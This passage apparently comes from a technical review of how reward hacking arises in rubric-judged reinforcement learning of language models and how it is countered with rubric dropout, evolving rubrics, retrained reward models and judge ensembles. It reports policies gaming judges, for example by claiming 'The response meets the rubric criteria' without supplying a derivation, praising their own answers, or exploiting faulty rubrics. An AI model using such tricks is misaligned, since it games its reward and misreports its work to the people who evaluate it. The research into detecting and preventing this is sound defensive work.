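Before training, Block Dropout uses a program to compare the wording of all the criteria in a rubric and group those with similar meanings. The mask then keeps or omits each group as a whole, so the three duplicates disappear together 50% of the time. The requirement's average contribution to the advantage stays the same, but for three identical criteria with weight $w$, the variance of that contribution rises from $3f(1-f)w^2\delta^2$ to $9f(1-f)w^2\delta^2$.

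Yang and colleagues also measured how much independent masks change the reward, using saved answers to eight science prompts. Omitting half of the criteria removed only 20% of the variation in reward between responses to the same prompt, so a random half of a rubric ranked the responses much as the full rubric did. They estimated that block masks remove about 30% of the variation.

In training, Block Dropout's late gold score was 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout's across both subjects and all three model sizes. It also reduced overclaim in every case. The 2.8-point gain is again in the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and comes from comparing the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, independent dropout scored higher, with 26.2 against Block Dropout's 25.1. Averaged over both pairs of runs, Block Dropout's gain is about 0.9 points.

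Grouping criteria by wording can catch those that repeat a requirement, but it misses different requirements that the judge misgrades in the same way. A criterion about ligaments and one about the upper age limit would be in different groups, even if the judge wrongly credited both when a response only implied them. Faulty criteria also remain in the pool. The same rubric awards a point if two synonyms for the injury each appear at least twice. A policy can earn that point by repeating the synonyms, and dropout would only reduce how often the point counts.

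### Favouring the most discriminating criteria

Other researchers have tried the opposite approach, emphasising the criteria that best separate the current responses. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that the policy learns nothing from many important criteria at a given moment because all of its responses meet them or none do. Their method, POW3R, temporarily shifts weight to criteria on which the verdicts differ but keeps the original weights for evaluation.

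If a share $p_j$ of the group meets criterion $j$, the standard deviation of its verdicts is $g_j=\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$. POW3R multiplies the criterion's weight by

$$\alpha_j=(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},$$

where $\bar g$ is the weighted average of $g$ across the criteria being compared and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Yang and colleagues tested it with $\lambda=0.5$ and kept the multiplier between 0.67 and 1.5.

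POW3R gives the most weight to criteria that half of the responses meet, much as an adaptive test that always picks the most informative item favours items that the candidate has an even chance of answering correctly. This preference overexposes some items in testing, and in training it can speed up the spread of a trick. Suppose that $\bar g$ is 0.25 and that one response in 16 satisfies a criterion by a trick. The criterion's multiplier is then about 1.0, and it rises to 1.5 once half of the responses use the trick. It falls only when most of the group has adopted the trick.

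POW3R had the lowest late gold score and the highest overclaim of all Yang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter medical runs. Its late gold score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training and 30.1 with half of the criteria omitted, and its overclaim was 42.2%. Its best score during training was 31.0, close to the ordinary run's 31.2, so it too did worse mainly after the peak.

This was one run in one subject, and a difference of 1.2 points could be chance. Yang and colleagues also simplified POW3R. They left out its balancing of categories of criteria, since their rubrics had no category labels, and they recalculated its multipliers from each new group instead of smoothing them over successive visits to a prompt. *RuACT* (2026) makes a similar simplification for its own comparison and describes the simplified version as the idea of variance-based reweighting rather than the full algorithm.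 Tyagi and Yunzhong He, who both helped create POW3R, also worked on Rubric Dropout, so this was not a test by a rival group.

Tyagi and colleagues report much better results. POW3R won 24 of 30 comparisons with ordinary training and reached the same plateau in a quarter to two-fifths of the steps. Yazdani and colleagues, using the strong GPT-5.5 judge, also found it 0.9 points better than ordinary training on average. But both groups measured success by rubric scores, and a method that learns faster from the judge's verdicts will raise those scores whether or not the verdicts are right.

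Another test by Yazdani and colleagues supports this explanation. They reversed some of the verdicts on 30% of the criteria and measured how closely the resulting advantages matched those from correct verdicts, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. POW3R did worse than the ordinary weighted sum on all four datasets at every error level they tried. At one error level in medicine, for example, POW3R scored 44.1 and the weighted sum 47.7. Wrong verdicts can make a criterion appear to separate the responses, and POW3R then gives it more weight.

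### How far the likeness to an exposure cap goes

Rubric Dropout's keep rate works like the pass probability in the Sympson–Hetter method, in that a random draw decides whether a criterion or test item is used. But a testing programme gives popular items a lower pass probability than neglected ones, while Rubric Dropout applies the same rate to every criterion. A generic criterion such as "well-organized" therefore remains far more common than one about ibuprofen. Yang and colleagues mention separate rates for individual criteria as a possible extension but did not test them.

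Masks also do little to interrupt the use of a generic criterion, because each prompt has its own mask. In the earlier example, each step has 64 prompts, and a fifth of their rubrics contain "well-organized". If masks omit half of the criteria, "well-organized" still counts for about six prompts in an average step. The chance that it counts for none is $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%. A bulleted summary therefore earns points at almost every step, although on fewer prompts.

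Criteria specific to one prompt have the opposite problem, because they were rarely reused. Yang and colleagues' main runs lasted about 1.3 passes through the prompts, so most rubrics were used only once or twice. The medical gold score peaked near step 240, about halfway through the first pass. The decline began before training had reused any prompt's rubric, so hiding part of a rubric on a later visit could not have prevented it.

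Scoring a random part of the rubric differs from exposure control in testing most clearly because a single policy learns from all its exposures. If it returns to a prompt five times and a random half of the criteria is omitted each time, each criterion has a $1-0.5^5$, or 97%, chance of counting at least once. Over a long run, the policy is therefore scored on nearly all of them. Because the selection is random, the policy also does best by satisfying the judge on every criterion. Scores near 98% on the full training rubrics suggest that it did.

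Dropout therefore probably helps more by making learning slower or noisier than by keeping criteria secret. One could check this by keeping every criterion in the reward and adding as much random noise to the advantages as dropout does. If that protected the gold score just as well, it would not matter which criteria the mask left out. Yang and colleagues did not include such a run.

### Rotating the judge's instructions

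A developer can also keep the rubric fixed and vary the prompt that tells the judge how to apply it. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a library for building and training language models that use tools. AgentTune randomly selects the judge's prompt for each call, so that the model being trained cannot adapt to one fixed wording. Its other defences against reward hacking include a limit on scores when the model retrieves too many documents and an option to rank a batch of responses together.

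Lyngkhoi and colleagues did not test whether the rotation works. In their main experiment, they trained a model to search legal contracts, rewarding it for answering correctly, finding the relevant evidence and using few searches. They intend the judge mainly for evaluating finished models, because calling it for every training response would be slow and bring little gain.

Drawing a random prompt for every call could also bring back the problem that shared masks avoid, because the judge could give two identical responses different scores if one call used a stricter prompt. Ranking all the responses in a single call would avoid this, as would using one randomly chosen prompt for the whole group. Even then, rotation would protect only against errors that depend on the prompt's wording, not against a preference for long answers that persists under every wording.

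## Writing new criteria and retraining judges during training

Rubric Dropout cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote, such as one about dosage in the ibuprofen rubric. Such omissions become easier to notice during training, because the policy's answers show what the rubric fails to rule out.

Several methods therefore write or revise criteria during training. They differ mainly in which answers they compare and how they check that a new criterion rewards the right thing.

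### Comparing the policy with its earlier self

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a user who asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. An answer with an irrelevant remark about the precipitate gets full marks, the same score as an answer that adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which they consider useful. They also cite policies that learned to praise their own answers with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often convinced the judge.

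Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for such gaps at every training step. For each prompt, it pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. Another language model, o3-mini, compares each pair and writes weighted criteria for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover. Its instructions are to use only what appears in one of the two responses, to favour criteria that separate helpful responses from ones that game the system, and to write nothing if nothing is missing. A second pass removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria, which are used alongside the whole original rubric for that update only.

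A short calculation supports the idea. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. Write $w_I$ for the weights of the missing criteria, $g_U$ for the average update that the complete list would produce and $g_R$ for the update from the incomplete rubric. Then

$$\|g_U-g_R\|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1 .$$

The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and the last factor is the total weight of the missing criteria. If new criteria supply half of that weight, the bound on the error halves.

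The bound assumes that the judge applies every criterion correctly and that every new criterion belongs on the true list. It therefore covers missing criteria, but not wrong verdicts or criteria that should not have been added. In the limewater example, a new criterion that rewarded the remark about carbon dioxide would reward a mistake, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on general and scientific prompts with human-written rubrics. GPT-4.1-mini judged answers during training, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged answers to held-out prompts, using human rubrics without any of the new criteria. OnlineRubrics improved on the fixed rubrics by up to 8% across these tests and several public benchmarks. Using a separate judge makes it less likely that the policy had only learned to get favorable verdicts from GPT-4.1-mini.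 The higher final scores show that answers improved, but they don't measure how much of the training reward was undeserved.

### Comparing the best response with a reference

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies evolving rubrics to a research assistant that searches the web and must support every non-trivial claim with a retrieved passage. It finds new criteria by comparing all the responses to a prompt with one another, according to *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026). This suits research questions, where one response may turn up evidence that nobody anticipated when writing the rubric.

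Li and colleagues object that both methods lack an answer of known quality. A difference between two responses may be incidental, and a model deciding whether one of them is a hack can rely only on its own knowledge. Their alternative, CARE, gives the model a reference answer to compare with. GPT-4.1 writes one for each prompt before training, with the rubric in its instructions. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 then check the answer for invented facts, unsafe content and genuine compliance with the rubric. Both accepted 93.8% of 10,000 candidates. People checked 200 of the answers that remained in the training set, and 199 passed.

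CARE examines only the highest-scoring response in each group, because a successful hack is most likely to be there. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares that response with the reference on each criterion the response satisfied. If the response satisfied a criterion by a trick, the larger model rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. If it finds no trick, it picks the most important difference in quality and uses it to sharpen an existing criterion or write a new one. The policy's response may be better than the reference, so the reference does not set an upper limit on quality.

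For example, one user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric required only that the output be a script. The policy returned Python code. After comparing this with the reference, CARE added a rule against programming scripts. In another case, the policy was supposed to give "detailed examples and specific studies" about music and plant growth but instead discussed possible mechanisms in general terms. CARE changed the criterion to require at least two named studies or experiments.

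A response that breaks a prohibition gets no reward at all. With $r$ for the ordinary reward and $s_k$ for the verdict on prohibition $k$ (1 if the response respects it, 0 if not), the reward becomes

$$r_{\text{veto}}=r\prod_k s_k .$$

Suppose the judge wrongly credits response D with stating the risk of ibuprofen, so D earns 1.00. CARE then adds a rule that the response must name the danger, not just send the user to a pharmacist. The rule is a prohibition, so it lowers D's reward to 0, provided the judge applies it better than the old rule. An ordinary criterion with weight 1.0 would lower the reward only to $2.0/3.0$, or 0.67.

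The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. Besides Arena-Hard, it includes two benchmarks that measure how well a model follows instructions.

| Reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Fixed rubric with two general criteria against hacking | 2.4 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
| OnlineRubrics | 3.2 | 79.0 | 61.1 |
| CARE, quality criteria only | 9.3 | 81.1 | 65.2 |
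| CARE, repairs only | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| CARE, repairs only, without the reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| CARE, complete | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

In this test, OnlineRubrics beat the fixed rubric in chat but did worse at following instructions. The full version of CARE did best on all three benchmarks, although each training step took 41% longer than with a fixed rubric.

Li and colleagues also tracked how often Gemini 3 Pro preferred the policy's answers to the GPT-4.1 references. With the fixed rubric, this win rate peaked near step 100 and then fell. Adding two general criteria against hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate averaged over three runs rose from 24% at step 100 to 35% at step 200 and 45% at step 300. The CARE policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B-Thinking, which had no part in training, also rose, from 30% at step 100 to 69% at step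 300. The gain against GPT-4.1 may therefore not come only from imitating GPT-4.1, whose answers had shaped the policy's rubrics.

When CARE's only revisions were new quality criteria, the win rate rose quickly, peaked around step 200 and then declined, whereas with repairs alone it stayed fairly stable but levelled off lower. A steady supply of new criteria was therefore not enough to prevent a decline. The curve cannot show whether the policy was exploiting flaws in the new criteria or the old ones.

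### Training the author of the rubric

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang et al., 2026) trains a rubric generator along with the policy. Both use the same base model, each with its own small set of trainable weights. At every step, the policy writes several answers, and the generator writes several rubrics from the prompt alone. A judge scores each answer under each rubric. The policy's reward for an answer is its average score across the rubrics, so a quirk of one rubric has less influence.

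The generator's reward has four equally weighted parts. The first is the spread of the rubric's scores across the answers, the second is how much its criteria differ in meaning, and the third is its similarity to a reference rubric written before training. The fourth is how much the policy's answers improve, as scored by the reference rubric, when the policy revises them using the new rubric. New rubrics replace the old ones at every step, so the generator carries over only what it has learned about writing them.

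They trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, with physicians' rubrics as the references. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter policy:

| Reward | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
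| EvoRubrics without reference rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

The gain over fixed rubrics was large, but smaller for an 8-billion-parameter policy, whose HealthBench score rose from 38.3 to 42.3. Part of the gain elsewhere made up for an earlier loss, because fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had lowered the smaller model's FollowBench score from 47.8 to 38.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so answers that exploited its errors in training could also score well in evaluation. The results therefore don't show whether EvoRubrics reduced reward hacking.

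OnlineRubrics again did poorly in comparison. On HealthBench, it scored 8.0 with the smaller policy, against 27.8 for fixed rubrics, and 37.7 with the larger one, against 38.3. Ding and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the low score with the smaller policy may have come from an unstable run. Still, two rival groups have failed to find the consistent advantage that Rezaei and colleagues reported.

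DynamicRubric also trains a generator, but this one reads the current responses before writing its criteria. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) explains this choice by noting that responses become more alike as a policy improves. Broad criteria such as clarity then apply to all of them, and the useful differences are specific to the prompt, such as a constraint that one response missed. Each round first trains the generator on responses from the current policy, then trains the policy with the new generator. A separate, fixed judge applies the criteria.

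With an 8-billion-parameter generator, the method gave better results than a reward model with 70 billion parameters or fixed rubrics from a generator with 235 billion. In a longer experiment, generators that had kept adapting to the policy trained it better than outdated ones. The Chinese company Tencent uses a model trained this way for all AI answers in WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In tests on live users, the model increased the number of searches, time spent and positive reactions.

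These tests did not depend on a language-model judge, but they compared the new model with the previous production model rather than with the same model trained on fixed rubrics. An increase in searches is also ambiguous, since people may search again because the first answer didn't help.

### What keeps a changing rubric on course

A generator that only has to separate responses may separate them by the wrong feature. If $\bar v_m$ is the share of responses that meet criterion $m$, and $w_m$ is its weight, part of DynamicRubric's reward for the generator is

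$$R_{\text{disc}}=\frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}.$$

Like POW3R, this reward favours criteria that half of the responses meet. Suppose four of eight responses state the ibuprofen risk and a different four open with a bulleted summary. The generator earns the same reward for a criterion about either feature. It would also earn that reward for a criterion that favours leaving the risk out, because reversing every verdict does not change $\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)$.

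DynamicRubric therefore adds a test on answers whose order of quality is already known. The generator writes criteria for the current responses without seeing the ranked answers, and the judge then uses those criteria to score the ranked answers. If the better of two ranked answers scores $S_1$ and the other scores $S_2$, the generator receives $\log\sigma(S_1-S_2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Scores of 0.8 and 0.3 give −0.47, and swapping them gives −0.97. For longer lists, the method sums over all pairs and gives more weight to answers near the top and to pairs with neighbouring ranks.

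Premise 3 requires replacement criteria to measure the same quality as the old ones. Testing programmes check this by pretesting and equating. Here, the ranked answers provide part of this check, as do CARE's reference answers and EvoRubrics' reference rubrics. Two experiments removed the reference to measure its effect.

In the first, CARE had to detect hacks without the reference answer. Its InfoBench score fell to 77.4, so these revisions were worse than keeping the rubric fixed, which scored 81.2. Li and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 check the decisions. Both models agreed with 95.2% of the decisions with the reference, but only 65.3% without it. People checking a sample agreed with 99.1% and 67.1%, respectively. Breaking one prohibition removes the whole reward, so a mistaken prohibition can leave good answers with no reward.

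The second experiment trained the EvoRubrics generator without reference rubrics. The generator had to distinguish between the answers, vary its criteria and help the policy score higher on the generator's own rubric. The policy's HealthBench score still rose to 34.0, but its scores on the other three benchmarks fell below those of the starting model. Ding and colleagues found that the generator had drifted towards the safety concerns prominent in its medical training data. It became much better at judging answers about safety, but its rubrics were less useful for guiding medical answers than those of the untrained base model. However, the fixed physicians' rubrics produced similar losses outside HealthBench, so drift was probably not the only cause, and training on a single subject may have been enough to produce these losses.

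A reference also passes on its faults. If physicians' rubrics mostly reward the presence of facts, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with the rubrics they studied, a generator rewarded for resembling them will tend to write rubrics that do the same. And if GPT-4.1 shares a bad habit with the policy, comparing their answers will not reveal it.

New rubrics may be faulty even when a strong model writes them and no drift has occurred. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write rubrics for questions that demanded an answer the supplied evidence could not support. One question asked for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence included no trials of preventing infection. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for answering 0.0%, as if the absence of trials showed that the drug had no chance of working. An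 answer designed to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest one that explained why the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

On 150 such questions, attackers exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model had written them. An attack counted if it scored at least as well as the honest answer while making a claim that the evidence did not support. These rates don't apply to ordinary training, because the attacker could read the rubric and the questions are unusually tricky. The rates also depend on which model checks the claims. When three models each checked the same 45 attacks on a harder set of questions, with the scores unchanged, the rates were 33%, 67% and 76%.

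On the same 45 hard questions, none of the attacks succeeded against rubrics written from a list of the claims the evidence allowed, so the fault lay mainly in the generated rubrics. A general reminder to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly, lowering the exploitation rate from 36% to 22% for the best of three models and from 67% to 49% for the worst.

Suppose one new rubric in ten is exploitable and their flaws are unrelated. If a prompt receives ten rubrics in succession, the chance that at least one is exploitable is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, but each bad rubric is used only until it is replaced. This is safer than keeping one bad rubric throughout. The advantage disappears if the same author makes the same mistake in every rubric.

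*RubricArmor* shows one way to check each revision. An attacker writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but contains a serious fault, and a separate judge has to confirm the fault. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer loses credit and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

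With the finished rubrics, the judge picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average across nine sets of answer pairs, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from making rubrics longer. When the attacker only described possible faults without writing an answer, average accuracy was 71.7%. On one set of difficult chat comparisons, it was 69.1%, below the 74.7% for unrepaired rubrics, which suggests that criteria against imagined faults can penalise good answers.

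All this happens before training, so RubricArmor can't react to what the policy learns later. The evidence that it reduces hacking is also indirect. On the 7-billion-parameter policy, a rival method had slightly higher ordinary win rates, but RubricArmor led once the scoring corrected for length and formatting.

### Replacing the reward model

Rewriting a rubric does not change the judge's own tendencies. Iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the reward model itself. Developers collect new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model on them and optimise the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the gold score in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and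 the reward models that trained it had 70 million or 160 million.

In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better answer in each pair. The experimenters trained a new reward model on these choices, starting from the same initial model each time, and then optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most conditions with eight random seeds, far more than any of the rubric experiments used.

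The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive at the same distance. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest comparisons did less well, and a sample from all rounds that was no larger than one round's data did only slightly better than that. Pooling therefore seems to have helped mainly by providing more data, not by covering a wider range of policies. Averaging the scores of successive reward models was no better than using the latest one when the models were small, but with larger models it came close to pooling by the fourth round.

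The policy's starting point mattered even more. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable approach. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds despite new reward models. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies raised the average score, but the most damaged runs did not recover.

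A formula from Li and colleagues helps to explain why early damage lasts. Compare a good answer $a$ with a bad one $b$ to the same prompt. Let $q$ be true quality, $\Delta_t$ the error in the reward at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ the size of the step. Under an idealised update, the odds after $T$ steps satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_T(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}+\sum_{t<T}\eta_t\,[q(a)-q(b)]+\sum_{t<T}\eta_t\,[\Delta_t(a)-\Delta_t(b)].$$

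Every past error remains in the last sum. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely, the step size is 1, and the good answer deserves 0.1 more reward. If a flaw in the reward gives the bad answer an extra 0.3, the log-odds of the good answer over the bad one fall by 0.2 at each step. After 20 steps, the bad answer is $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as the good one. If a perfect reward then replaces the flawed one, the log-odds rise by only 0.1 per step, so the two answers take another 40 steps to become equally likely again. If the replacement has the same flaw, the log-odds keep falling.

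Actual training may recover even more slowly, because a policy can learn only from answers it generates. At odds of 55 to 1, only about one in seven groups of eight responses would contain the good answer. In the other groups, the new reward would have no good answer to reinforce. Wolf and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to recover to the policy's answers becoming less varied after prolonged optimisation.

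This result supports replacing reward models, with two qualifications. First, the new reward models learned from fresh verdicts by the gold model, which kept them tied to the quality the experiment was measuring. Rubrics written by a language model have no such source of correct verdicts. Second, in the best design, each policy trained against only one reward model. Each round used what the last policy had revealed to correct the reward model, then trained a new policy from the start, much as a testing programme might give a corrected test to candidates who had never seen the old one.

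### New wording and new content

Paraphrasing a criterion changes only its wording. The methods above also change what the criteria require, so their gains cannot show whether paraphrasing alone would protect against reward hacking.

An experiment with the judge's instructions comes closer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained a policy on scientific questions, each with a fixed rubric. The policy had first learned to imitate answers by a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. During reinforcement learning, it increasingly claimed to have met the requirements without doing so. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it described the steps a derivation would contain and added that "The response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to another policy's answer that contained actual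 formulas.

After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers. Wang and colleagues had the same judge grade the flagged answers again, with added instructions not to credit mere claims of correctness or compliance. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. They also tested a policy that had instead prepared by writing its own answers while the larger model guided its choice of each token. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and its score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

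The judge could therefore recognise many of its mistakes when its instructions warned of them, even with the same rubric. But the warning was a new rule rather than a paraphrase, and Wang and colleagues applied it only after training. A policy trained against the warned judge might have found another way to exploit it. In a separate run, the larger model had no instructions to maximise the score, but after reinforcement learning it wrote outlines that earned credit without supplying the required content.

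Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of their 45 hard questions. On 27 questions, the attacker succeeded against some of the six and failed against others, so a second draft can lack a flaw that the first one had. However, the drafts could differ in content as well as wording, and some verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the test under identical conditions. The attacker also wrote a new answer for each rubric, so the experiment doesn't show whether an answer that exploits one draft would also exploit the next.

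EvoRubrics tested a version whose generator wrote new rubrics throughout training but was not itself trained. This version did better than fixed rubrics written by physicians, but worse than the full method. Its advantage over the fixed rubrics may not come from variety, because the rubrics' author and content also changed, and the version averaged several rubrics for every answer.

None of these experiments tests the effect of paraphrase alone. A suitable test would train one policy on fixed criteria and another on the same criteria, reworded at each visit. People would first have to confirm that the versions required the same things, and a stronger judge would have to score both policies. If the policies learned the same shortcuts at the same speed, rewording would have given no protection. That is the likely result for response D, whose implied warning would probably earn credit under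 any phrasing. Paraphrase is more likely to help with errors that depend on a particular word, such as the broadcast script that turned out to be Python code.

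## Scoring with several judges

A reworded criterion still goes to the same judge. If that judge gives credit for anything a response implies, a developer may do better to add other judges, in the hope that they make different mistakes. The developer then has to combine their verdicts into one reward.

Response D in the ibuprofen example never states the risk. It deserves a reward of 0.50, but a judge that wrongly credits the essential criterion gives it 1.00. Response A deserves 1.00, but a judge that wrongly withholds credit for stating the risk gives it 0.50. With five judges, the developer could average their rewards, take the lowest reward, decide each criterion by majority vote, or rotate through the judges one at a time.

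| Case | Average | Lowest | Majority vote | One in turn (mean of five turns) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| D, one judge wrong | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D, four judges wrong | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| D, all five wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, one judge wrong | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Taking the lowest reward prevents undeserved credit as long as one judge scores the answer correctly, but it also lets a single harsh judge halve the reward for a good answer. A majority vote discards an error made by a minority of the judges, but an error shared by a majority determines the reward. Using the judges in turn gives the same average reward over a full cycle as averaging all five each time, with a fifth of the judge calls. None of these rules corrects a mistake that all five judges make.

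### Ensembles of reward models

The early evidence comes from reward models trained on preferences. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with an ensemble of five reward models instead of one. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold scores and labelled the pairs of answers used to train the ensemble. All five reward models trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In one version, the researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters.

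Besides the average and the lowest score, Coste and colleagues tried a rule that penalises disagreement. If $R_i$ is the score from reward model $i$, $k$ is the number of models and $\bar R$ is their average, the reward is

$$\bar R-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2 .$$

When one judge in five wrongly credits response D, the average is 0.60 and the variance is 0.04, so $\lambda=0.5$ lowers the reward only to 0.58. The right value of $\lambda$ therefore depends on the scale of the scores.

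The first test used best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt and small reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over single models by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The lowest-score rule and the disagreement penalty showed no over-optimisation, but averaging led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

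In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which also limited real improvement.

These conditions favoured the ensemble. The gold model defined quality and the label errors were random, so the labels contained no consistent mistake that all five reward models could learn. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences for two of its three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion.

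The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, so they could compare ensembles that shared pretraining with ensembles that didn't. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But once a policy had optimised against one of them, the others often disagreed with it, especially those with different pretraining. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different best responses out of 16 more than half the time.

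In a summarising task with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time on average. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with separately pretrained members were also the least likely to make the policy worse after it peaked.

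That evaluation used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues had a different language model compare the responses, the comparison showed more reward hacking. An evaluator trained on the same data as the judges can make the same errors and so miss some of the reward hacking.

Five habits emerged despite the ensembles. With a reward for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%, although people had not preferred lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence they shared with the source text. With a reward for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. The ensemble's members all rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores did not remove the incentive.

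Ensembles can also help when a developer retrains reward models over several rounds. Wolf and colleagues found that different ways of combining reward models performed about equally well in their experiments, so they suggest choosing by how much compute each needs. Averaging and the lowest-score rule helped larger reward models more than smaller ones.

### How much five judges are worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection is lost when judges share errors. Suppose each of $J$ judges has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of two judges have an average correlation of $r$. The variance of their average error adds up $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$, then divides by $J^2$:

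$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)r}{J}=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)r}.$$

The effective number of judges, $J_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of judges with unrelated errors that would give an equally accurate average. Statisticians have long used the same formula in survey sampling, where people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers. With five judges and $r=0.6$, $J_{\text{eff}}$ is $5/3.4$, or about 1.5. As $J$ grows, $J_{\text{eff}}$ approaches a ceiling of $1/r$.

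| Correlation of errors | 5 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Two judges with a correlation of 0.1 count as about 1.8 independent judges, which is more than any number of judges with a correlation of 0.6 can provide. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore look for a judge that makes different errors before adding more of the same kind. Models from different companies may still make similar errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families amounted to about two independent votes. Shared errors also explain why a five-judge vote in Yue and Vance's experiments still rejected correct answers about former states.

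A simple program can sometimes provide a different kind of check. The library in *AgentTune* (2026) caps any judge's score at 0.2 if the response shares no vocabulary with the documents the model retrieved. A policy could satisfy this crude rule by copying a few words, but the rule's mistakes are largely unrelated to those of a language model.

### What a search can exploit

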